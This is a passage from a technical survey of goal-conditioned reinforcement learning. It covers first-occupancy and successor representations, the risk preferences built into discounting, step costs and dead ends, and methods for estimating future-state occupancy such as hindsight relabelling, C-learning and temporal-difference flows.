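where $T$ is now the first arrival anywhere in $G$. The two parts no longer separate, because how the agent arrives affects whether it can stay. *GCHR* (2025) works with the distribution this requires, the discounted probability that the first arrival in the goal set happens at each particular state.

### Keeping only the first arrival

Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, drop the second factor and learn the first for every target at once. Their first-occupancy representation is $F^\pi(s,x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{T_x}\mid S_0=s]$, where $T_x$ is the hitting time of $x$. It satisfies $F(x,x)=1$ and, for $s\neq x$,

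$$F^\pi(s,x)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\pi(s'\mid s)\,F^\pi(s',x).$$

The recursion for $F$ differs from the Bellman equation for $M$ only in that it stops at the target, so an agent can also learn $F$ with TD updates. For the coin-tossing policy in the fork, $F$ is slightly higher for the junction (0.45) than for $g_3$ (0.405), which reverses their order by occupancy.

With $F$, one can no longer score a goal made up of several states by adding their entries. For the goal "$J$ or $g_1$", the sum is $0.45+0.2025=0.6525$, but the correct first-arrival score is 0.45, since the agent only reaches $g_1$ by going through $J$. Multiplying $F$ by a reward function instead gives the value of a task in which each state gives its reward only once, on the first visit. This suits foraging, where food is gone once eaten. An ordinary decision process would need a record of every state visited so far to represent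 such a task.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared successor features with the first-arrival version on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car swings back and forth to climb a hill. They trained both for 20,000 steps without reward, on policies that each used a fixed amount of power, and then used them to choose a policy for reaching a random location quickly. Successor features gave higher values to policies that slowed the car near the location, because the car then spent more time there. This overestimated the value of the chosen policies and led to worse choices, while the first-arrival version came close to the best available. Since the task was to arrive quickly, the result is evidence of what happens when the representation doesn't fit the task, and successor features might well have done better if the task had been to park the car.

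### The gamble inside the discount

Suppose one route reaches the goal at step 10 for certain. Another reaches it at step 2 half the time and otherwise never. With an agent that stays on arrival, or with a first-arrival reward, the scores are

$$0.9^{10}=0.349\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\times0.9^2=0.405.$$

The agent takes the risky fast route, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it would do so whenever the chance of success was above 43%. Choosing $\gamma=0.9$ therefore means implicitly accepting failure up to 57% of the time to save eight steps. Above $\gamma=0.917$ the agent prefers the safe route, which at $\gamma=0.99$ has a value of 0.904, compared with 0.490 for the fast route.

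Discounting also makes an agent that is certain to reach the goal prefer risky arrival times. Because $\gamma^T$ is a convex function of $T$, arriving some number of steps early raises the score more than arriving the same number of steps late lowers it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin toss between arriving at step 1 and at step 99 scores 0.45, while a certain arrival at step 10 scores 0.35. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss, even though its average arrival time is five times longer. This property of discounted utility is well known in economics. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) cites an experiment in which people made five choices between lotteries over time, and only 2.9% of them were risk-seeking in every choice. Few users are therefore likely to share the agent's consistent preference for risky arrival times.

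Similarly, in *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026), simulated investors with a stronger taste for timing risk more often reached their target early and more often missed it altogether. One remedy is to set patience and caution separately. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines three attitudes to risk with two ways of discounting in a small grid world with six possible targets, and each of the six combinations has a different optimal plan.

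A deadline can also change which route is better. If the agent has ten steps and no discount applies, the certain route scores 1 and the fast route 0.5. With nine steps, the certain route scores 0. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that three common objectives can require different policies in the same environment: occupancy, being at the goal at exactly step $K$, and reaching it at some point within $K$ steps. In their example, an agent can jump a river, with an 8% success rate from one spot, or walk round by a slower bridge. If too little time remains to cross by the bridge, the agent should jump. They also note that occupancy is equivalent to the exact-step objective when $K$ is geometrically distributed and unknown to the agent, as in the random check described earlier.

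In a deterministic environment, with a complete state as the goal, the shortest path is optimal for occupancy and for any window. If the agent can also wait in place, going straight to the goal and waiting there is optimal for exact timing too, provided the goal is within reach by step $K$. Testing an agent on a deterministic maze therefore may not reveal which objective it has learned.

### Step costs and dead ends

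With a discounted step cost and an episode that ends at the goal, a run that arrives at $T$ costs $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$. The expected return is therefore

$$-\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}.$$

This increases with $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, so it ranks policies the same way as the first-arrival reward. The risky route therefore still ranks above the certain one, with a discounted step cost of 5.95 against 6.51. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* describes its discounted step cost as equivalent to minimising the number of steps. This is true when arrival times are certain, but not always when they are random, as the coin toss between arriving at step 1 and step 99 shows.

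Without the discount, the cost is the number of steps, and minimising its expectation is the stochastic shortest path problem. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the standard conditions. Goal states are absorbing and have zero cost. At least one policy must be *proper*, meaning it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and any policy that may fail from some state must have infinite expected cost there. Under these conditions, the agent turns down the gamble, and would also turn down a 99.9% chance of arriving at step 2 in favour of certain arrival after a million steps.

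*Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, a post about converting rewards into goals, defines "proper" as requiring only a positive probability of being at the goal at some finite time, and infers that the total cost is finite. This condition is too weak for a single starting state, because the 50% gamble meets it and has infinite expected cost.

If every policy has some chance of failing, every policy has infinite expected cost and the criterion cannot rank them. Kolobov and colleagues call a state a dead end if no policy can reach the goal from it, and they offer two repairs. One is for failures with a finite cost, such as missing a concert after buying the ticket, and it gives the agent a penalty $D$ for failing. If the penalty applies only in dead ends, a state from which the goal can still be reached can look worse than a dead end. For example, let $D=100$, and take a state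 whose only action costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is $1.01+0.99\times100=100.01$, while a dead end's is 100. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and take the penalty $D$.

Their other fix handles failures to which no one would assign a finite cost, such as deaths on Everest. The agent first maximises the probability of arrival and then, among the policies that achieve the maximum, minimises the expected cost. A large enough $D$ leads to the same behaviour. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the first stage to find the dead ends. It gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and identifies the dead ends as the states with an optimal value of zero.

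Discounting can be seen as a soft version of the penalty, since it penalises never arriving by exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma=0.999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ approaches the probability of ever arriving, and differences in arrival time only break ties. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods which minimise steps implicitly assume the agent always reaches the goal. Discounted methods do not assume this, but $\gamma$ determines how heavily they penalise failure, so whoever sets it ought to know the size of that penalty.

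### Goal probabilities and quadratic costs

Control engineers usually penalise distance instead. At each step the controller pays a cost proportional to the squared distance from the target, which provides feedback everywhere and not just at the goal. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, compare this with occupancy. Let $q_t$ be the probability density of landing on the goal at the next step, given the present state and action. They assume that this density is bounded and that $0<\gamma<1$, and show that for any policy

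$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log q_t\ \le\ \log\Big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t q_t\Big).$$

The proof is Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logs is at most the log of the average. The left side is a dense objective, and the right side is the log of the goal's occupancy density, counted from the next step. If the noise is Gaussian with unit variance, $\log q_t$ is minus half the squared distance from the goal to the predicted next state, plus a constant. A low quadratic cost therefore guarantees a minimum occupancy density at the goal, but a high density does not guarantee a low cost. The two sides are equal only if $q_t$ is constant.

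Suppose an agent is one unit from the goal, with a wall in between. It can stay there, or step back to a distance of four, then reach the goal at step 2 and stay there. If the penalty at each step is half the squared distance and the discount is 0.9, the total penalty is 5 for staying and $0.5+0.9\times 8=7.7$ for the detour, so the agent never moves. Occupancy is 0 for staying and 0.81 for the detour, so maximising occupancy favours the detour. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) warns of such conflicts between maximising a return and reaching a target region.

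In deterministic systems $q_t$ is either zero or infinite, so Lawrence and Mesbah replace it with a Gaussian-shaped reward, $\exp(-\tfrac12 d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal. With this reward, the agent behind the wall gets a normalised score of 0.61 for staying and 0.87 for taking the detour.

They also argue that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, the best policy for occupancy achieves strictly higher occupancy than any linear controller derived from quadratic costs. They base this on the equation for the best action being nonlinear, but a nonlinear equation can have a linear solution. If the next state is $x+u$ plus noise and there is no penalty on actions, the rule $u=-x$ aims every step at the goal, and no policy can beat it on either objective. The quadratic controller in their set-up differs from this rule because its cost also penalizes the size of actions. The case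 for occupancy is stronger where the goal is many steps away, or where the agent can't push the state in every direction.

The analysis extends to agents that see only noisy measurements and must keep a belief, a probability distribution over the true state. The reward becomes the expected density at the goal under that belief. Lawrence and Mesbah connect this to dual control, in which a controller both steers the system and probes it to learn how it behaves, and suggest that the goal reward links steering and probing. The reward cannot link them within a single step, because averaging over the possible next measurements gives the density under the current belief. Probing helps in later steps, when a better-informed agent can steer more accurately.

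In their first experiment, they trained four policies over 75 steps to swing up and balance a simulated double pendulum, with a fully known model and no noise. Each policy combined a Gaussian-shaped or quadratic objective with the Adam or SOAP optimiser. Only the Gaussian objective with SOAP balanced the pendulum consistently. The quadratic objective balanced it briefly with SOAP and never with Adam. Four policies on one task are weak evidence for a general claim, and the choice of optimiser clearly mattered as well.

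The second experiment used a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements and two unknown reaction parameters. Lawrence and Mesbah trained six agents, pairing each of the two rewards with three levels of uncertainty during training, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes with random parameters. Agents with the goal reward spent more time near the target concentration when training had included the full uncertainty. Agents with the quadratic reward did about equally well at all three levels. The experiment measured time near the target with a sum of Gaussian-shaped scores, which resembled the goal reward. The result supports the goal reward for users who care about time near the target, but is weaker evidence for users who care about the size of the errors.

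### Setting the goal up

Anyone who sets up a goal-reaching agent has to choose the discount, the tolerance, which features count, and what happens when the agent reaches the goal. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024) specifies all four in its definition of goals. It uses no discount, and on arrival the agent moves to a sink state and receives no further penalty. Mistakes look different depending on which of the four choices is wrong.

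If the discount factor is too low, the agent takes risky shortcuts near the goal and acts indecisively far from it. At $\gamma=0.9$, a goal 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003, which errors in the value estimates can easily exceed. If the factor is too high, the agent reaches the goal reliably but slowly, because delay barely lowers its score. At $\gamma=0.999$, arriving at step 10 scores 0.990 and arriving at step 20 scores 0.980. A designer can choose $\gamma$ by deciding how much delay is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of failure. For example, accepting 50 more steps to remove a 10% risk of failure requires $\gamma^{50}\ge0.9$, so $\gamma$ must be at least 0.998.

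If the tolerance around the goal is too tight, the success rate stays at zero throughout training, even when the agent visibly gets close. If it is too loose, the agent stops at the edge of the region or elsewhere near the goal. The width of a Gaussian-shaped reward works like a tolerance. In the wall example, increasing the width from 1 to 3 makes staying put score 0.946 and the detour 0.942, so the agent goes back to standing behind the wall.

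Including too many features in the goal makes the agent try to match irrelevant details, such as the pose of the arm after it has placed the block. With too few, the recorded success rate is high, but people watching the agent disagree that it has reached the goal. The trolley that rolls through its target is an example of having too few features, and adding "at rest" to the goal fixes the problem under either reward.

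Training episodes should end at the goal if the task ends there in use, and continue if it doesn't. An agent whose training episodes always ended on arrival has no experience of being at the goal, and may overshoot or drift away if the task continues. If training continued after arrival but only the arrival matters, the agent may approach too slowly, as the cars on the hill did. The choice also affects how to interpret the learned values. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that a value can be treated as a distance in steps only if the episode ends at the goal, while treating it as a future-state probability doesn't require this. *C-Learning* (2020) points out that in continuous spaces, Q-values for a reward of 1 at an episode-ending goal cannot be densities, because they lie between 0 and 1, whereas a density can be any non-negative number.

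Ending the episode can also backfire with the wrong reward. Under a Gaussian-shaped reward, an agent that hovers half a unit from the goal forever scores 0.88, while one that finishes immediately scores 0.1 from a single reward, so the agent will hover. A penalty of 1 per step creates the opposite problem, an incentive to end the episode early. If a crash also ends the episode, crashing after one step gives a total discounted penalty of 1, while reaching a goal ten steps away gives 6.51. The agent therefore learns to crash unless the designer adds a penalty for the steps it avoided.

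## Estimating future occupancy from recorded experience

So far we have computed occupancies from a known transition rule. An agent usually has only a record of transitions in which it took action $a$ in state $s$ and ended up in $s'$. It has to use this record to estimate how much time it will spend in each state under a given policy, including states it has visited once or never.

### Rewards that almost never arrive

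The obvious method is TD learning on pairs of a state and a goal. The agent draws a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ and, independently, a goal $g$, and updates

$$V(s,g)\ \leftarrow\ V(s,g)+\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{s=g\}+\gamma V(s',g)-V(s,g)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. All value enters through the indicator, which is 0 unless the goal happens to be the state the agent was in. In the fork, that happens in one draw out of six if the six states are equally common in the data. In larger spaces it soon stops happening. If states are spread evenly over a space with coordinates between 0 and 1, and each coordinate has to match to within 0.05, a random state matches a random goal about one time in ten in one dimension and one time in a million in six. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, tested this method on a simulated torus, where each action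 shifts one coordinate and some noise is added. In six dimensions it learned nothing.

Making the reward larger doesn't help. Suppose there are $N$ equally common states and the reward for a match is $N$, so that the average reward per draw is 1. The agent then receives a reward of $N$ once in $N$ draws on average and 0 otherwise, so the reward has variance $N-1$. In a continuous space, the reward is infinite with probability zero.

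When there are few states, one can avoid drawing a goal by updating the values of all goals, including $g=s$, after every transition. This is Dayan's method, and it amounts to running TD separately on each column of $M$. It is impossible when $M$ has infinitely many columns.

### Every visit reaches some goal

Blier and colleagues keep the average of the naive update but remove the random draw that makes it so noisy. Every visit to $s$ is a success for the goal $s$, so we know in advance which goal the reward belongs to and can add the reward's contribution directly.

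The derivation starts from the Bellman equation for $M$ in a continuous space,

$$M(s,dx)=\delta_s(dx)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[M(s',dx)\big],$$

where $\delta_s$ is the Dirac term, a spike of mass 1 at the current state. Let $m_\theta(s,x)$ be a model of the density of $M$ relative to the data distribution $\rho$, for example a neural network with weights $\theta$. The model should match the right-hand side of the equation, so we minimise the squared difference between them, averaged over states $s$ and $x$ drawn from the data. Holding the right-hand side fixed, the step that reduces this loss is the average of

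$$\partial_\theta m_\theta(s,x)\Big(\frac{\delta_s(dx)}{\rho(dx)}+\gamma\, m_\theta(s',x)-m_\theta(s,x)\Big).$$

The fraction is the infinitely rare, infinitely large reward. Averaging over $x$ means integrating against $\rho(dx)$, which cancels the denominator, and integrating against a spike at $s$ simply sets $x=s$. The whole reward term becomes $\partial_\theta m_\theta(s,s)$, which is finite and requires no luck to observe. The update for one transition from $s$ to $s'$ and one independent state $x$ from the data is then

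$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ \underbrace{\partial_\theta m_\theta(s,s)}_{\text{reward}}\ +\ \underbrace{\partial_\theta m_\theta(s,x)\,\big(\gamma\, m_\theta(s',x)-m_\theta(s,x)\big)}_{\text{propagation}}.$$

After every transition, the reward term raises the estimate for being in $s$ when starting from $s$. The propagation term moves the estimate for a random target $x$ towards $\gamma$ times the estimate from the next state. It contains no reward, so on its own it would shrink all estimates to zero.

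The two terms balance when the estimate is correct. In the fork, for example, if all six states are equally common in the data, the correct density from $g_1$ to itself is $6\times10=60$. Each time the agent is in $g_1$, the reward term raises this entry by 1. One time in six, the random target is also $g_1$, and the propagation term then contributes $0.9\times60-60=-6$, which averages to $-1$ per visit.

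If the model leaves out the spike for the present visit, the reward term becomes $\gamma\,\partial_\theta m_\theta(s,s')$, because the first visit the model includes is the one to $s'$, which comes one step later and is discounted once. The propagation term stays the same.

Blier and colleagues prove that the new update has the same average as the naive one, with finite variance as long as the model is smooth and bounded. The convergence results for ordinary TD also apply to the new update. It converges with a finite table if the agent keeps sampling every pair of states, and with a linear model on a finite state space if the transitions come from the policy's own long-run behaviour. There is no general guarantee for a neural network trained on another policy's data.

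The method changes slightly when the agent adapts its policy to the goal. To learn optimal values, Blier and colleagues add the first action as an input and replace $m_\theta(s',x)$ with the highest value over next actions. To evaluate a given goal-conditioned policy, Blier and Ollivier use a model with three inputs: the current state, the goal the agent is pursuing, and the state whose visits the model counts. The model gives the value of a goal when the last two inputs are the same. Because they are separate inputs, the reward term can also count a visit to $J$ by an agent heading for $g_1$.

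The update solves the problem of rewards that never arrive, but a reward still has to spread from the state where it occurs to the states that lead there. The reward term acts only where the start and the target are the same, and the propagation term still uses a random target. Most random targets have little to do with the current transition, so the transition carries little information about them. The network must also represent very large values near the target and small values accurately elsewhere. Blier and Ollivier give both problems as likely reasons why their methods failed on a simulated robot arm that had to push a block.

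### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with rare rewards by changing which goals the agent trains on. Suppose the agent set out for $g_1$ and ended up in $g_2$. HER keeps the recorded states and actions, but in some training examples it replaces $g_1$ with a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory, such as $g_2$. It then recomputes the reward, so that the failed attempt at $g_1$ also serves as a successful attempt at $g_2$, and applies ordinary Q-learning.

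Blier and colleagues doubted that this solves the problem in continuous spaces. With noisy movement and a reward of 1 for an exact match, the true Q-function is zero everywhere, so if HER learns anything else, it isn't learning this Q-function. If the reward is infinite instead, so that the Q-function has a meaningful density, HER's updates are infinite too. They noted that HER might work unchanged where an agent can reach a state exactly, but left the question open.

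Blier and Ollivier answered much of it later that year. They proved that HER has no bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every state, even when the reward requires an exact match. In such an environment, the state and action fully determine the next state, so choosing the goal after seeing what happened cannot favour lucky transitions.

HER can overestimate the value of an action whose outcome is random. Suppose there are 100 states and an action that moves the agent to a random one, where it stays forever. With a reward of 1 in the goal and $\gamma=0.9$, the action's true value is $0.9\times0.01\times10=0.09$ when the goal is any state other than the current one. If HER always replaces the goal with a later state, every recorded jump appears to have reached its goal, so the estimate is $0.9\times10=9$. The agent would then choose the jump over a route guaranteed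 to reach the goal in ten steps, which has a value of 3.49. If HER replaces the goal only half the time and the original goals are random, the estimate is still about 4.5.

Blier and Ollivier prove that adding such an action to any finite environment makes HER overestimate its value. In their experiments, HER failed on the torus with this action, while the naive method and their own update learned. But HER learned fastest on the ordinary torus, which is also noisy, so a biased estimate can still be good enough to act on. *USHER* (2022) keeps the relabelled goals but reweights the examples to remove the bias, and reports higher rewards in a range of stochastic environments.

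### Learning occupancy with a classifier

One can also use states from later in a trajectory without treating them as goals the agent intended to reach. It is enough to ask how much more often a state follows a particular action than it appears in general. In the example above, a random jump makes every destination about as likely as it was anyway, and that is the answer the data will give. Eysenbach and colleagues turn this comparison into a classification problem:

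1. Pick a recorded state and action, $(s,a)$, from some trajectory.
2. Draw a number of steps $k$ from the geometric distribution, so that $k$ has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$.
3. Look up the state $k$ steps later in the same trajectory. This is the positive example, a draw from $p(g\mid s,a)$.
4. Do the same from an unrelated state and action. The result is the negative example, a draw from the overall distribution $p(g)$.
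5. Train a critic $f(s,a,g)$ to tell positive from negative examples.

The critic outputs any real number, and the function $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a probability that the example is positive. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(f(s,a,g^+))+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\big)\big].$$

To find the best possible critic, fix $s$, $a$ and $g$. The state $g$ turns up as a positive example with probability $p(g\mid s,a)$ and as a negative one with probability $p(g)$, so its contribution is

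$$p(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\,\log(1-\sigma(f)).$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $p(g\mid s,a)(1-\sigma(f))-p(g)\,\sigma(f)$. Setting it to zero gives $\sigma(f)/(1-\sigma(f))=p(g\mid s,a)/p(g)$, and the left side equals $e^f$. Hence

$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

In the fork, suppose all examples start from $s_0$ and the agent tosses a fair coin at both choices. After action L, the occupancy of $g_1$ is 0.405. Averaged over both actions, it is 0.2025. The ratio of the first to the second is 2, so the critic outputs $\log 2=0.69$, and the classifier gives a probability of two thirds that the example is positive. After action R, the agent can never be in $g_1$, so the best output is minus infinity, and a real critic's output keeps falling for as long as training continues.

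The ratio measures how much an action changes the chance of a future state, but not how large that chance is. The critic also outputs 0.69 for $J$ after action L, although the occupancy of $J$ is only 0.09. Like the density of $M$, the ratio is enough to rank actions for a single goal, but one has to multiply it by $p(g)$ to compare goals or to get the occupancy.

The ratio also depends on where the examples start. If half of them start from $J$, the overall occupancy of $g_1$ rises to 0.326. The ratio for L then falls to 1.24 and the critic's output to 0.22, even though the policy and the environment are the same.

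The training code can also shift the critic's output. Eysenbach and colleagues process examples in batches of $N$ and use each positive example as a negative for the other $N-1$ starting points. Their published code weights all these pairs equally, so the critic gets $N-1$ negatives for every positive, and its optimal output is lower by $\log(N-1)$, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. The ranking of actions stays the same, but with that batch size $e^f$ underestimates the occupancy ratio by a factor of 255.

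InfoNCE, a related objective, trains the critic to pick the true future state from $N$ candidates. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change which one scores highest, so the optimal scores are determined only up to an arbitrary added amount. This amount can depend on $s$ and $a$, so it could distort comparisons between actions. Zheng and colleagues remove it by dividing $e^f$ by its average over random states, since a correct ratio should average 1 over those states.

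### Whole trajectories or single transitions

The method just described is a Monte Carlo method because it takes future states directly from complete trajectories. If the trajectories come from the policy of interest and are long enough, the examples are exact draws from that policy's occupancy, and errors in the critic cannot affect them. However, the estimate has high variance because a state many steps away depends on many random events. Short trajectories also cause bias. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 60% of draws from the start of a 50-step trajectory land beyond its end, and discarding them shifts the estimate towards the near future.

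The larger limitation is that a trajectory records only what happened under the policy that produced it. After the agent improves its policy, its earlier trajectories still describe the old policy. Pooling trajectories recorded under different goals gives the occupancy of an average policy. One can reweight trajectories by how likely the new policy was to choose the same actions, but these weights vary enormously over many steps.

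TD methods need only single transitions. *C-Learning* derives one from the recursion for occupancy, counted from the next step:

$$p(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(g\mid s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action the new policy would take in $s'$. The first part supplies a positive example with weight $1-\gamma$, which is simply the recorded next state. The second part calls for a state from the new policy's future after $s'$, and no such state exists in the data. C-learning takes a random state $g$ instead and gives it the weight

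$$w=\frac{p(g\mid s',a')}{p(g)}=e^{f(s',a',g)},$$

which the critic itself provides. The objective for one transition and one random state becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\log\sigma(f(s,a,s'))+\gamma w\log\sigma(f(s,a,g))+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g))\big),$$

with $w$ held fixed while the critic learns. The random state $g$ counts as a negative example with weight 1 and as a positive one with weight $\gamma w$.

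In the fork, taking L leads to $J$. Under the coin-tossing policy, the occupancy of $g_1$, counted from the next step, is 0.5 from $J$ and 0.225 from $s_0$, so $w=0.5/0.225=2.22$ and $\gamma w=2$. The best output for $(s_0,L)$ and $g_1$ is again $\log 2$, which the critic learned from a transition that didn't reach $g_1$.

TD methods can join trajectories. Suppose one recording runs from $s_0$ through $J$ to $g_2$, and another starts at $J$ and goes to $g_1$. No recording goes from $s_0$ to $g_1$, so a Monte Carlo estimate gives this route an occupancy of zero. A TD method learns the value of $J$ from the second recording and passes it back to $s_0$ through the first. For a policy that turns towards $g_1$ at $J$, it can recover the correct occupancy of 0.81.

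However, TD estimates are biased until the critic is correct at every state and action that the targets depend on, because an error at $s'$ becomes part of the target for $s$. If the new policy chooses an action in $s'$ that never appears in the data, the target depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. With a finite table and enough data, the errors disappear, and *C-Learning* proves convergence for that case.

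The measured differences mostly favour TD. *C-Learning* compared the estimated and true occupancies in a continuous version of a gridworld by their KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. On data from the policy being evaluated, the Monte Carlo and TD versions did about equally well, and Q-learning with hindsight relabelling had more than three times the error. On data from another policy, the TD version did better than the Monte Carlo version, and its error was a modest 14% lower than Q-learning's.

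Users of relabelling have to hand-tune the share of goals drawn at random rather than from the next state. Comparing the weights in the two objectives suggests a share of $(1+\gamma)/2$, or 0.95 at $\gamma=0.9$. In the same experiments, this was close to the best value, and Q-learning did worse than a uniform guess when the share was far from it.

Zheng and colleagues applied the same recursion to InfoNCE. They used a five-by-five gridworld, where they could calculate the true occupancy of a random policy, and measured each method's average absolute error on datasets of 1,000 to 10 million transitions. Their method needed about 6,500 transitions to match the error its Monte Carlo counterpart reached with 10 million, roughly 1,500 times less data. It needed 130 times less data than C-learning and 20 times less than a TD-trained table of $M$.

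These factors probably overstate the savings in data. All methods trained for 50,000 steps whatever the size of the dataset, so a method that learns slowly would seem to need more data than it does. All of them also levelled off at an error above zero. The evidence on joining trajectories is more direct. In the same gridworld, the TD method found routes between starts and goals that no single recording connected, and the Monte Carlo method did not. When 95% of the recordings took a long path and 5% a short one, only the TD method found the short path.

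One can also combine the two approaches. On two tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, *C-Learning* got better results from a mixture of its Monte Carlo and TD objectives than from TD alone.

### Models that generate future states

A critic scores a given future state, whereas a generative model produces future states. The generative model is more convenient for estimating an arbitrary reward, because we can average the rewards of the states it generates. It is less convenient for a rare goal, because if a region has an occupancy of 0.001, only about two of 2,000 generated states will fall in it.

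*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* trains its γ-models with the same recursion. For a recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, the target is $s'$ with probability $1-\gamma$ and, with probability $\gamma$, a state that a slowly updated copy of the model generates from $s'$. The model learns to generate these targets from $s$. Using the copy makes the targets change more slowly than the model does.

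The paper builds this model as either a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated states from targets, or a normalising flow, which transforms random noise into a state and can also calculate that state's density. The flow version matches the logarithm of its density to the logarithm of the target density, using only one observed next state. This is correct in deterministic environments, but with random transitions it only optimises a bound, because the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

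A γ-model compounds fewer errors in use than a one-step model because it makes fewer jumps, but it accumulates errors during training, when it learns from its own predictions. The paper calls this trade-off inescapable, though a user can adjust the balance by choosing the $\gamma$ used in training. The evidence for the model's accuracy is mainly plots for a pendulum and a two-link arm, in which its predictions look similar to the true occupancy up to $\gamma=0.95$. The flow was more reliable than the GAN, especially at high discounts.

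Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) say in *Temporal Difference Flows* that such models struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps, and propose using flow matching to go further. A flow-matching model starts with random noise and moves it along a learned velocity field until it becomes a sample. To train one, we take noise $x_0$ and a real example $x_1$, pick a point on the straight line between them, and fit the network to output the velocity $x_1-x_0$ there. Many such lines pass near any given point, so the network learns the average of their velocities.

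The simple way to learn occupancy is to use the γ-model's targets as the examples $x_1$. Most of them come from the old model, which carries noise all the way to a finished state. Training then draws a new line to that state from fresh noise. This is wasteful because the old model already gives the average direction at each point. Farebrother and colleagues therefore use the old model at $s'$ to carry the noise only partway, and train the new model at $(s,a)$ to match the old model's velocity there. The recorded next state still enters through ordinary flow matching, with weight $1-\gamma$.

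With perfect optimisation, both versions converge to the true occupancy, but one has noisier training steps. Farebrother and colleagues prove that, when both start from the same suitable model, the simple version's steps have extra variance proportional to $\gamma^2$, so its disadvantage grows with the horizon.

The models were tested on simulated control tasks in four domains, with $\gamma=0.99$. They were trained on 10 million transitions from an exploring agent, then used to predict which states other policies, trained separately for each task, would visit. The table gives two errors for each model, averaged over tasks and three training runs. The first is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn the predicted states into the true ones. The second is the mean squared error of the values calculated from the predictions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is another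 kind of generative model.

| Domain | Flow, copied velocities | Flow, simple version | GAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 0.021 / 8.7 | 0.062 / 356 | 0.203 / 1,257 | 0.410 / 1,822 |
| Cheetah | 10.6 / 135 | 12.3 / 229 | 24.0 / 2,463 | 83.8 / 1,284 |
| Quadruped | 14.5 / 142 | 15.7 / 525 | 36,772 / 2,635 | 60.3 / 1,156 |
| Walker | 11.9 / 28 | 13.5 / 225 | 24.5 / 3,691 | 111.7 / 2,458 |

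The distances are in the units of each domain's state, so they are comparable only within a row. Rewards in this kind of benchmark usually lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 100. On that scale, the best flow is typically off by 3 to 12 points and the GAN by 35 to 60. Farebrother and colleagues report an average tenfold improvement from copying velocities, but the improvement varies widely by domain. The squared value error falls about 41-fold in the maze but less than twofold for the cheetah.

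A third version reuses the old model's noise for the new line instead of drawing fresh noise, and does almost as well as copying velocities. But when curves replaced the straight lines, this version's squared value error rose by 310 on average, while copying velocities worked as well as before.

*Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) trains its occupancy models with a variant of this method that uses the next recorded action. This avoids querying the model on actions absent from the data, but the trained model describes the behavior of the people or agents who made the recordings rather than that of a new policy.

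### Checking an estimate

The simplest test is total mass. For any state and action, the density of $M$ should average $1/(1-\gamma)$ over the data, and $e^f$ should average 1 over states drawn from $p(g)$. For $(s_0,L)$ in the fork, the ratio is 1 for $s_0$, 2 for $J$, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and 0 for the other states, so the average is

$$0.1\times1+(0.045+0.2025+0.2025)\times2=1.$$

*C-Learning* ran this test on its own critic, which passed, and on Q-learning with relabelling, whose total was consistently below 1. The total was furthest below 1 when most goals were random, which was also when Q-learning worked best. Values with a low total therefore can't be read as probabilities, but they may still work for choosing actions.

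Passing the test reveals little about where the mass is. For example, a critic that outputs 0 for every input passes. A generative model always passes, because each state it generates counts as one draw. With a goal-conditioned policy, the test only makes sense if the agent's goal stays fixed while the target state varies.

The Bellman residual tests whether estimates for neighbouring states agree. For an estimate $\hat M$, it is the difference between $\hat M$ and $I+\gamma P\hat M$. Blier and colleagues show that applying the Bellman equation shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a factor of $\gamma$. It follows that

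$$\|\hat M-M\|\ \le\ \frac{\|\hat M-(I+\gamma P\hat M)\|}{1-\gamma},$$

where the norm is the largest total error in any row. The true error can thus be ten times the residual at $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred times at $\gamma=0.99$. Suppose the estimates for $g_1$ in the fork are all 1% too low. The residual is then zero at $s_0$ and $J$, and 0.01 at $g_1$, where the actual error is 0.1.

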